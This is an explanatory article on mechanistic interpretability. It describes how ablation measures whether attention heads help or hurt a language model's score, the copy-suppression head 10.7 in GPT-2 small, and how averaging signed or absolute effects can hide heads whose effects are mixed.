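# Attention heads that lower a score, and how to average the effects of heads that both help and hurt

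## What does it mean for an attention head to help or hurt?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It carries information from one place in a text to another, and even a small transformer has more than a hundred heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often want to know which heads matter for a given task. They usually test a head by switching it off and measuring how well the model does without it. The model often does slightly worse or about the same, but sometimes it does better.

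Each such test on one input gives one number. A head may help on some inputs and hurt on others, so whether it counts as useful, harmful or idle overall depends on how the researcher combines the numbers. The number for a single input also needs a careful definition.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A transformer first turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer typically has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own.

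Heads and MLPs all deliver their results in the same way, by adding a vector to a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. Nothing overwrites it. A later component can undo an earlier one only by adding the opposite vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by an "unembedding" matrix to get one raw score per vocabulary token, the logit, and a function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

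p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Only differences between logits count here, since adding 1 to every logit leaves every probability as it was.

Textbooks usually say that the model joins the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies the result by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as each head adding its own vector independently, so it makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in newer models of roughly two to four billion parameters.

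What a head adds depends on two separate pieces of machinery. Its query-key (QK) circuit compares the current position with the positions up to and including it, and produces attention weights that sum to one; these fix which tokens the head reads from. Its output-value (OV) circuit fixes what the head writes for each token it reads. Leaving out some scaling, the head's output at position i is

output(i) = sum over j of A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j)

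where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the attention weight from the QK circuit, and the matrices W_O and W_V make up the OV circuit. Two heads can therefore attend to exactly the same word and do opposite things with it.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes heads of both kinds in GPT-2 small. The model's task was indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next token is "Mary". Three heads in the late layers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two others, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number), also attend to names but lower the logits of the names they attend to.

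### The head effect and its sign

Let s(x) be some score of the model on input x, with higher meaning better, and let s(x without h) be the score after removing head h. The head effect is

e(h, x) = s(x) − s(x without h)

A positive effect means that the head helps on that input, and a negative effect means that it hurts.

Many published papers subtract the intact model's score from the altered one's, which reverses the sign of the head effect. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model and tabulated the change in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Removing one head in the first layer changed the score by −0.53, and removing one in the third changed it by +0.24. As head effects these become +0.53 and −0.24, so the first head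 helps and the second hurts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, also subtract the intact score from the altered one, while the "accuracy drop" of Li and Subramani has the same sign as the head effect. When the quantity is a loss, where lower is better, "altered minus intact" is already positive for a helpful head, because altering that head raises the loss.

### Removing a head

Removing, or ablating, an attention head means replacing its output with another vector, because the later layers need some vector as input.

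Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs, which removes only what varies between those inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name appears twice, which the model uses to solve the task. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another input, so the later layers receive a vector the head actually produces.

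These can give quite different numbers. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score on one prompt, 1.5 on average over a reference set, and 3.0 on another prompt that the researcher happens to draw for resampling. If nothing later in the model reacts, the head effect on the first prompt is +2.0 under zero ablation, +0.5 under mean ablation and −1.0 under this particular resample. The head and the input have not changed; the baseline has. (Averaging over many resamples would bring the last figure back to +0.5, but only because this toy case is linear.)

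Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can damage a model. It deletes information about the input, and it can "spoof" the later layers by feeding them something misleading. To limit the second kind of damage, they searched for the constant vector that disturbs the model's predictions least. For the median component on the IOI task, using this vector did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If they are right, much of what the common methods measure is disturbance caused by the replacement itself.

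Whether a head appears to help or hurt can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the prompt, then restored one head's original output to measure how much of the right answer came back. Head 0.10 looked harmful when they corrupted the repeated name with random noise, but not when they replaced it with the other name. Earlier evidence suggested that this head helps by flagging the repeated name. They tentatively suggest that the noise broke the head's normal behaviour, since a head in the first layer receives the noisy vectors directly.

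### Direct and total effects

A head's vector stays in the residual stream until the end, where the unembedding matrix turns it into a change in the logits. This change is the head's direct effect. Later heads and MLPs also read the stream, so the vector changes their outputs too. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which includes the direct effect and these downstream changes.

A head's direct effect on the gap between "Mary" and "John" is approximately the dot product of the head's output and the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. This is approximate because the model rescales the residual stream just before the last step. Wang and colleagues used a more careful procedure, path patching, which changes the head's output only along chosen routes. They count routes through MLPs as direct but not routes through other heads, so "direct" has a slightly different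 meaning in their work.

A head's direct and total effects can be very different. Some heads in the IOI task affect the answer indirectly, by changing where the three heads that write "Mary" attend. Later components may also compensate for a missing head, which is known as self-repair. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites an estimate that they replace about 70% of what the lost component contributed. A head with a direct effect of +1.0 would then have a total effect of only +0.3. A head whose removal barely changes the score may therefore still contribute a lot in the intact model.

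### Which score?

This literature often uses loss, accuracy and logit difference as scores. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and training minimizes it. On a single input, accuracy is 1 if the correct token has the highest logit and 0 otherwise. The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, for instance "Mary" minus "John".

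The fourth, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, works differently. It measures how far the ablated model's probabilities q have moved from the intact model's probabilities p:

KL(p, q) = sum over tokens of p(token) · log( p(token) / q(token) )

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Since it is positive whether the prediction gets better or worse, it can't show whether a head helps or hurts.

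The same behaviour can look strong or middling depending on the score. Across 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names and ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to tokens other than the two names, which the first two scores leave out.

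An invented example with the Mary and John prompt and a three-token vocabulary shows what this does to head effects. The intact model gives "Mary" a logit of 5, "John" 2 and "the" 3. Removing one head at a time from the intact model, head A's removal lowers "Mary" to 4, head B's raises "Mary" to 6, and head C's lowers both names by 1. The loss column below uses natural logarithms and shows minus the loss as the score, so higher is better.

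| Head removed | Logits left (Mary, John, the) | Effect on logit difference | Effect on accuracy | Effect on minus loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 3 | +1 | 0 | +0.24 | 0.08 |
| B | 6, 2, 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 4, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.18 | 0.06 |

Head A raises the logit difference by a full point but has no effect on accuracy, because "Mary" ranks first with or without it. Head B hurts, but its KL divergence is positive and close to head A's. Head C makes the model more likely to predict a name but doesn't help it pick the right one, so the head improves the loss but not the logit difference. Whether that is a flaw in the logit difference depends on what the researcher wants to know. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) state in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the metric and the input that supplies the replacement vector both define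 the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores and trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree. This is mainly because components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so the same addition changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever its starting value. Adding 2 to a logit, however, may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Because the logit difference can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, they advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

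Probability is an especially poor metric for detecting harmful heads. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corrupting the prompt had already cut the probability of the right name to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10, one of the two heads that push names down, had an effect of −0.022, which was too small to meet their detection threshold, but they did detect it using the logit difference.

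### A cheaper estimate

Ablating every head of GPT-2 small separately on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 runs of the model. For smaller units it becomes hopeless: Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a large Google DeepMind model. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes for a small change in each component's output. Write a for the head's actual output and r for the replacement. Then

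e(h, x) ≈ (gradient of s at a) · (a − r)

This is a first-order approximation that treats the score as linear between a and r, and its result is called an attribution score. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all heads, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of heads. When r is zero, the formula reduces to the head's output times the gradient, which is essentially what Michel et al. used to rank heads for removal.

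Linear estimates are inaccurate for some heads. If a head already puts almost all its attention on one token, small changes barely move it, so the gradient is small even when a full replacement would redirect the attention. Kramár and colleagues also describe how estimates can fail when the effects through the two routes above nearly cancel. If a large positive direct effect is offset by a large negative indirect effect, a modest error in one of them can make the estimate many times too small.

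*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of attribution patching's error to the curvature of the network downstream of the head. Across 14 pairings of a model with a task, the average error on the five most important components ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, head 4.11 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. The paper proposes a check that compares the next term of the approximation with the first. When the two are similar in size, the estimate can have the wrong magnitude or even the wrong sign. Because a wrong sign would make a head that helps look like one that hurts, or the reverse, there is good reason to confirm the interesting cases by ablation.

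Testing GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts with either method gives 1,000 signed numbers for each of its 144 heads. That is too many to read one by one, and a claim like "head 10.7 hurts on this task" requires a single number per head. The researcher therefore has to choose how to combine a head's positive and negative effects into one number.

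## Which heads lower a score, and what are they doing?

Single-head ablations by Michel and colleagues gave an early sign that some heads lower a model's score. They worked on the encoder of their translation model, the half that reads the English sentence, and zero-ablated its 96 heads (six layers of 16) one at a time. Only eight removals changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount. Four lowered it by 0.31 to 0.53 points, and the other four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24 points. These changes are all small compared with the intact model's score of 36.05.

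Some of these results may be due to chance. At the threshold of p < 0.01, a head with no real effect passes about once in a hundred tests, so testing 96 heads should produce about one false positive, which could well be one of the four that look harmful. The tests also aren't independent, because they all compare against the same intact model on the same sentences. BLEU went up after 71 of the 96 removals and down after only 22. The intact model may well have scored slightly low on this test set by chance, so that almost any small change looked like an improvement. That seems more likely than three quarters of the encoder's heads doing harm.

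Michel and colleagues repeated the ablations on a second test set with a different kind of text. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, so the table isn't all noise. But that correlation includes the few heads that help a lot, and we can't tell from it whether the four harmful heads would stay harmful.

BLEU is also little help in working out what a harmful head does, because it grades a whole set of translations at once and there is no single right word whose logit researchers could track. They needed a simpler task to study this.

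### Two heads that push the right name down

Wang and colleagues chose a task with one right answer and traced that answer backwards through GPT-2 small. Their circuit for the Mary and John prompt contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and they sort those 26 into seven groups.

In rough outline, a few heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John", or to the word after it, and write a signal into the residual stream that this name has appeared before. Another group, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carries the signal to the last word of the prompt, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John". Those later heads are the three that raise the logit of "Mary" (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). Wang and colleagues call them name movers because they copy whichever name they attend to. With this signal, they give 59% of their attention to "Mary" on average.

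Path patching showed that only a few late heads have a large direct effect on the logit difference. The effect is positive for the name movers and negative for 10.7 and 11.10, the two heads that push names down, so Wang and colleagues named these two the negative name movers.

The weights show the same reversal. To test whether a head copies, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, applied the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only there, and converted the result into logits. They then checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. For each name mover, it was for more than 95% of the names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they flipped the sign of the OV matrix to test the negative name movers, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. These two heads therefore seem to copy names with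 the sign reversed. The test involves no ablation, so the result can't be an artefact of ablation.

Each of the two heads also compensates for the other's removal. Wang and colleagues removed them from the circuit while mean-ablating the heads outside it. With 11.10 already removed, removing 10.7 raised the average logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. With 10.7 already removed, removing 11.10 raised it from 3.27 to 4.07. So once the other head is gone, 10.7 has an effect of −0.94 and 11.10 has an effect of −0.80, which are large compared with the full model's score of 3.56. Testing the heads only one at a time would underestimate their combined effect.

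Wang and colleagues guessed that training leaves these two heads in place because they help the model hedge. Loss is especially high when the model is confidently wrong, so a head that reduces its confidence somewhat could be useful. The guess is hard to check on this task because GPT-2 small almost always ranks the right name higher, leaving hardly any mistakes to hedge against.

### A negative head that helps

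The same kind of head can also raise the score. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the name task on GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family. They found one active negative mover, head 19.1, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, as 10.7 does. But 19.1 attends only to the second mention of the repeated name. On the Mary and John prompt that would be "John", the wrong answer, so lowering its logit would widen the gap in favour of "Mary". Head 19.1 contributed more to the logit difference than any other head in their test of direct effects.

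So "negative" describes what a head writes, and a negative head can have a head effect of either sign. Heads 10.7 and 19.1 both subtract, one from the right name and the other from the wrong one.

Head 19.1 does very little on a second task, Colored Objects. A prompt in this task might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only about half the time. Head 19.1 could help by lowering the scores of the two wrong colours, but it typically puts less than 5% of its attention on the colours. Most of its attention goes to the first token of the prompt, which researchers usually read as a sign that a head is doing little.

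Merullo and colleagues then forced the head to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy from 49.7% to 78.1%. They needed the correct answers to know which colours were wrong, so this isn't a way to improve the model. But it shows that the head's output machinery works on colours as well as names, and that the head lacks a signal for where to attend on this task. If they had measured only its head effect on Colored Objects, they would have found a number near zero and might have concluded that the head does nothing.

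### The opposite of induction

A second puzzle came from repeated text. Language models contain induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier. If "Barack Obama" appears in a text and "Barack" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Obama" and raises its logit. Researchers at Anthropic found that large models also have a few heads that attend to the same place but lower its logit, and described them as "anti-copying prefix search" heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls them anti-induction heads.

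McDougall and colleagues suspected that these were the same heads that push names down. They scored heads from several model families on how much each directly lowers the right name on name prompts, and on how much it directly lowers the right next token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest on both. Wang and colleagues had seen a hint of this, since their negative name movers also lowered the right token on repeated random sequences.

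Random tokens have no subjects or indirect objects, so a head that behaves the same way on them as it does on the name task is probably not doing anything specific to names. Someone who had studied only the name task might easily have thought it was.

### Copy suppression, step by step

The explanation that McDougall and colleagues propose is copy suppression. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war". It has three steps:

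1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that is already in the text. Here, by the time the residual stream at "and" reaches layer 10, it points towards "love" as the next word.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love". Its QK circuit gives a high attention weight to a token in the text when the model is currently predicting that token.
3. The head's OV circuit writes a vector that points away from "love", which lowers its logit. The probability that "love" loses goes to the other tokens, including "war".

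In a blog post on the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that without head 10.7 the model completes the phrase with "love and love".

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the head usually does this by running GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, an open copy of the web text that the model learned from. They looked at the 5% of predictions where removing head 10.7 made the most difference, which account for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if it passed three checks, one for each step. A token from the text had to be among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, among the two tokens that the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens that the head lowered most. In their sample, 80% passed. In one example, about Adobe users with weak passwords, the model tends to predict a second "Adobe" right after the first, and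 the head lowers that prediction in favour of "passwords".

That sample comes from the cases where the head matters most, so it may overstate how well the theory fits. The tests on the weights don't have this problem, because they cover the whole vocabulary.

For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues examined what the head would write if it attended to only one token. The attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most for 84.70% of the vocabulary, and in the bottom 5% for 98.86%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". They also checked cases in real text where the head put more than 10% of its attention on an earlier token. In 78.24% of those, the attended token was among the ten most lowered. When it was among the ten but not first, the head had usually lowered a closely related token even more, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons".

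The test of the QK circuit computes where the head would attend if the model were predicting only one particular token. The results form a table with a row for each predicted token and a column for each token the head could attend to. In 95.72% of the rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal, which means the head would attend most strongly to the same token the model is predicting.

A head that simply attends to earlier copies of the current token could also produce a strong diagonal, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. To check for this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with the current token in place of the predicted token. The diagonal became much weaker, which suggests that head 10.7 does respond to the token the model is about to predict.

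### How much of the head is copy suppression?

The figure usually quoted from this work, 76.9%, comes from an ablation that deletes everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression. If the head's effect on the model's predictions remains, copy suppression was most of what the head did.

The head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to, and the ablation trims this sum in two ways. First, it keeps only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and replaces the others with their averages. After "All's fair in love and", it keeps the contribution from "love". Second, it keeps only the part of each remaining contribution that directly lowers the logit of the attended token. If the vector from "love" also raises "peace" through some other direction, or raises "love" itself, the ablation removes that effect.

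McDougall and colleagues then compared this with an ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect. They measured how far each one moved the model's predictions from those of the intact model, using KL divergence averaged over web text:

share preserved = 1 − (KL after the special ablation) / (KL after mean ablation)

A share of 100% would mean the trimmed head does everything the real one does, and 0% would mean trimming does as much damage as removing the head's direct effect.

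*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) also applied each half of the ablation separately. The first version of the paper added a harsher test of the attention step, which recomputed where the head attends using only how strongly the model predicts each token, and left the head's output alone.

| What remains of head 10.7 | Share preserved |
|---|---|
| Only contributions from strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
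| Only the lowering of attended tokens | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words added and a fitted scale and offset for each token | 61% |

The last two rows affect how far to trust the third. In the first three, the head still uses its real attention weights, and the ablation only filters them. Those results show that the head mostly attends to tokens the model is predicting, but not that the prediction alone draws the attention. When McDougall and colleagues tried to reproduce the attention from the prediction, they lost most of the effect. They understand fairly well what the head writes, but something else in the residual stream also affects where it attends, and they don't know what it is. In their blog post, they call this the main limitation of the project.

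The 76.9% should also be compared with other heads' scores. Applying either half of the ablation to other heads in the last three layers often preserves more than 50%. Head 10.7 scores higher than any of them on the full test, but a score well above zero is apparently not hard to get.

The share preserved also depends on the measure. KL divergence is barely affected by changes to tokens that were unlikely to begin with, even when one of them is the right answer. McDougall and colleagues found that the share preserved was 82% when they used the average change in loss instead, and 45% when they used the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. Copy suppression seems to account for most of the head's net benefit, but for much less of the small, scattered effects it has on the loss in both directions.

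### Why the head hurts on names and helps on web text

On the name task, head 10.7 does the same thing it does after "All's fair in love and". The name movers have made "Mary" the top prediction and "Mary" appears in the text, so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. But this time the prediction was right, as it is on every prompt in the dataset, because Wang and colleagues built the prompts that way.

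On web text, some of the tokens that the model is about to repeat are right and some are wrong. A little calculus shows when it pays to lower them. Suppose that the model gives a token probability p, and that in such cases the token really does come next a fraction q of the time. If a head lowers the token's logit by a small amount d, the average loss changes by about

(q − p) · d

This is negative whenever p is larger than q, so the loss improves. A head that lowers predictions is therefore useful when the model is overconfident about them.

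In an invented example, a model gives repeated tokens a probability of 60%, but they come next only half the time. A head then lowers their logits just enough to bring the probability down to 50%. This raises the loss by 0.18 when the repeated token is correct and lowers it by 0.22 when it isn't, so the head reduces the loss by 0.02 on average. On a dataset like the name task, where the repeated token is always correct, the same head raises the loss by 0.18 every time.

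McDougall and colleagues found that ablating the direct path from head 10.7 to the logits raised the model's average loss on web text by about 0.010, from roughly 3.03. Ablating its indirect paths, through later parts of the model, added only 0.0016. By this measure, 10.7 helps on average, with a head effect of about +0.01, although it hurts on almost as many individual tokens as it helps.

That figure can't be compared directly with the effect of −0.94 on names because the two are in different units. It is an average loss over all kinds of web text, where most words give the head little to do, while −0.94 is a logit difference on prompts that always contain something for the head to suppress.

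If the head trims overconfident predictions, removing it should make the model more confident. McDougall and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when the probability is concentrated on a few. Most heads lower the entropy through their direct effect, but the negative heads raise it, and 10.7 raises it the most.

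The second was calibration. A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70% probability come next about 70% of the time. McDougall and colleagues used a score that is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain. Most heads raise this score, while 10.7 and the other negative heads lower it, and 10.7 again has the largest effect among them. They also say that removing 10.7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This looks like a slip, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident.

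These results fit Wang and colleagues' hedging idea quite well, but they don't prove it. A head that lowers the model's top prediction will nearly always raise the entropy, regardless of why the head exists, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on calibration could be incidental.

### Why do such heads form?

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories and label all of them speculative.

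The first theory is that these heads limit overconfidence. Once a token has a probability close to 1, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is right, but still increases the loss if it is wrong. Training might therefore produce a head that lowers the logit in such cases. The entropy and calibration results support this theory, but they also fit the other two.

The second theory is that the heads correct indiscriminate copying by earlier heads. Most words are more likely to appear in a text once they have appeared before, so heads in early layers may learn to predict repeats of almost any word. A later head could then learn to lower the scores of implausible repeats, such as the second "love" in "love and love".

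The third theory is that suppressing heads counteract an effect of sharing one matrix between input and output. In a model that does this, the current token's own vector pushes the model towards predicting that token again, and a suppressing head could cancel that push. McDougall and colleagues also found negative heads in models with separate matrices, so the theory can't be a full explanation. But it might explain why the strongest ones they found were in GPT-2 small and a set of similar models from Stanford, all of which share the matrix.

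Head 10.7's failure to suppress function words doesn't help us choose between the theories, because all three predict it. A text that contains "of" isn't much more likely to contain another "of", so there is little crude copying to undo. The output vectors for function words are also shorter than average, so there is less overconfidence and a weaker push from the shared matrix.

McDougall and colleagues also warn that the reason a head forms early in training may differ from the main way it lowers the loss later. Separating the two would require looking at saved copies of a model from different stages of training to see what came first.

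*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies how models learn the name task over training, using models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Partway through training, the models' performance dips below chance. The paper finds that writing the repeated name is already harmful at the bottom of this dip, and that suppression develops later. To follow the suppression, the experimenters picked the head in each finished model whose removal most weakened the preference for the right name. This head attends strongly to the second mention of the repeated name in all three models, with average attention of 93%, 34% and 53%. They then followed it back through training.

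Copying comes first and suppression second, as the clean-up theory requires. This is some evidence for the theory, but the order also fits an overconfidence theory, since a model has to make confident predictions before anything can temper them. These heads also resemble head 19.1 more than head 10.7, in that they help by lowering the wrong name's score. The way the experimenters chose the heads guaranteed this.

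*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) studies tiny transformers that learn to sort lists, and finds that one head sometimes learns to copy tokens while another attends to the same tokens and suppresses them. In GPT-2 small, the suppressing heads come after the copying heads and can read their output, but in the sorting models the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output or react to a mistake in it. The paper describes the suppressing head as supporting the dominant copying head by slightly adjusting its output. Training can apparently produce a pair of opposed heads without the three-step mechanism, and perhaps for a different reason.

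### Does this hold in larger models?

The copy suppression finding holds in part for larger models, and the effect seems to weaken with size. McDougall and colleagues repeated their attention test on every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on the name task. They also found copy suppression in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters, although it was weaker there than in GPT-2 small.

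For the published version, McDougall and colleagues added Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both contain heads that suppress copies on ordinary web text, most clearly 26.28 in the smaller model and 30.24 in the larger. But these heads have much smaller direct effects on the logits than those in GPT-2 small. Some of them also don't show anti-induction on random tokens, so the two behaviours are less closely linked. On the name task, the heads in the Llama models didn't divide into positive and negative groups. McDougall and colleagues think that these models may solve the task differently, and that larger models spread a behaviour over more heads.

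In their blog post, they add that no other head they looked at was as clean an example of copy suppression as 10.7. But they kept finding heads with broadly negative OV circuits in the Llama models, which suggests that subtraction is still common there even if pure copy suppression isn't.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) looks at questions with several right answers, which the model has to list without repeating itself. The model raises the scores of all the right answers at once and lowers the scores of those it has already given. The experimenters cut the model's attention to its earlier answers and found that this attention had been lowering the old answers and raising the new ones. This suppression is useful and, much like copy suppression, depends on tokens already in the text.

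The experimenters also measured how often each head promotes tokens and how often it suppresses them. Most heads did a moderate amount of both.

Head 10.7 is therefore probably an unusually simple case. It does mainly one thing nearly everywhere, yet its effect is negative on one dataset and positive on another. The largest model in these comparisons of single heads, Llama-2 13B, dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, so we don't know whether today's leading models contain a head like 10.7. If they are more like the models in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, many of their heads will raise some tokens and lower others within the same task, and averaging such a head's effects will mean adding numbers with opposite signs.

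## How does averaging signed effects hide a head's work?

The simplest way to get one number per head is to average its effects over all inputs. When a head helps on some inputs and hurts on others, the positive and negative effects partly cancel. A head that changes nearly every prediction can therefore have an average close to zero, just like a head that does nothing. Taking absolute values can prevent this, depending on the step at which the researcher takes them.

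### Three averages

For N inputs, the signed mean of head h is the plain average of its effects:

signed mean = (1/N) · sum over x of e(h, x)

Researchers who only want to know how much a head matters often drop the sign. They can do this after averaging or before it:

size of the mean = | (1/N) · sum over x of e(h, x) |

absolute mean = (1/N) · sum over x of | e(h, x) |

Suppose a head has effects of +3 and −1 on two inputs. The signed mean is +1, so the size of the mean is 1, but the absolute mean is 2. The size of the mean is never larger than the absolute mean, and the two are equal only when no effects have opposite signs. The gap between them therefore measures how much has cancelled:

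cancellation share = 1 − (size of the mean) / (absolute mean)

In this example the share is 0.5. It is 0 when all the effects have the same sign, and 1 when help and harm cancel completely. Kramár and colleagues use the same formula and call it the cancellation ratio.

Papers use the word "absolute" for both of the unsigned averages, so it helps to check the formula. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as its "absolute expected impact", which is the absolute value of the mean. But when they estimate this contribution from gradients, they average the absolute values, because gradient estimates are rough, and if estimates with opposite signs cancelled, an important component could get a score near zero and be missed.

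The estimate therefore approximates a different quantity from the contribution. If a component has large effects that cancel, its estimate is high but its contribution is close to zero. The paper's procedure uses the estimates to choose a shortlist, then measures the contribution of each component on the list by replacing its output. Such a component would make the shortlist and then be rejected because its measured contribution is small. By the paper's definition it is a false positive, and Kramár and colleagues say false positives cause little trouble because they are caught when their contributions are measured. However, someone looking for heads with mixed effects would want to keep it.

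Kramár and colleagues report that effects often cancel across prompts. Their evidence comes from Pythia models of several sizes on a reduced version of the name task, with one sentence template and six names, which gives 120 pairs of prompts. The cancellation is surprising because the prompts differ only in the names, so most components might be expected to do the same thing on all of them.

### Four heads on 100 inputs

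An invented example shows which heads each average fails to distinguish. Head A raises the score by 0.5 on every input. Head B raises it by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Head C lowers it by 0.5 on every input. Head D has no effect, but its measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6, perhaps because the method is only roughly accurate.

| Head | Effects | Signed mean | Size of the mean | Absolute mean | Cancellation share |
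|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 on all 100 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | +2 on 50, −2 on 50 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −0.5 on all 100 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | Random error only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0.48 | about 0.9 |

The signed mean separates A from C, but it is about zero for both B and D, even though B has by far the largest effects of the four heads. The absolute value of the mean is worse, because it still doesn't separate B from D and also makes the harmful head C look the same as the helpful head A.

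With the absolute mean, B stands out at last. But A, C and D now have nearly the same value, so a head that always helps, a head that always hurts and a head that does nothing all look alike. D's value comes entirely from measurement error. Errors that follow a bell curve have an average size of about 0.8 times their standard deviation, and 0.8 times 0.6 is 0.48. More inputs won't bring this down, because the absolute mean settles at 0.48 and not at zero. (Researchers can correct for the error if they know how large it is.)

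The cancellation share alone doesn't distinguish B from D either, since it is high for both. D's is slightly below 1 because 100 random errors seldom average to exactly zero. Together, the signed mean and the absolute mean separate all four heads here, but only because B's effects are so large. If B had effects of +0.48 and −0.48, both of its averages would match D's.

B's signed mean also depends on the mix of inputs. If B helped on 60 of the 100 inputs, its signed mean would be +0.4, and if it helped on only 40, the mean would be −0.4. Even if inputs where B helps and inputs where it hurts are equally common, a random sample of 100 will typically give a signed mean about 0.2 above or below zero. Two researchers could therefore study B on similar data and disagree about whether it helps slightly or hurts slightly, when it has a strong effect on every input.

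None of the three averages is much use for a head that rarely acts. Suppose a head raises the score by 6 on one prompt out of 120 and does nothing on the others. The cancellation share is 0, but all three averages are only 0.05 because the 119 zeros dilute the effect. Kramár and colleagues saw this in a few components that respond to one name, and note that their measure of contribution gives such components little weight. This is a fault only if the researcher cares about the rare prompt.

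### Mixed effects on ordinary text

Real heads in GPT-2 small also have mixed effects, though not as neatly as head B. McDougall and colleagues measured how the loss on each next-token prediction changes when they ablate the direct effect of head 10.7, the copy-suppressing head. These changes were nearly symmetric around zero, so the head hurts almost as often as it helps. Its average benefit of about 0.01 is therefore probably what remains after larger effects in both directions mostly cancel.

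On a random sample of web text, McDougall and colleagues found much the same for almost all the heads in layers 9 to 11, the last three layers of the model, not just for negative heads like 10.7. Most of these heads have a harmful direct effect on more than 25% of predictions. Two heads, 8.10 and 9.5, do harm on a majority of predictions and still help on average. Head 8.10 is also the only head in the first nine layers whose average direct effect on the loss is above the level they treat as small.

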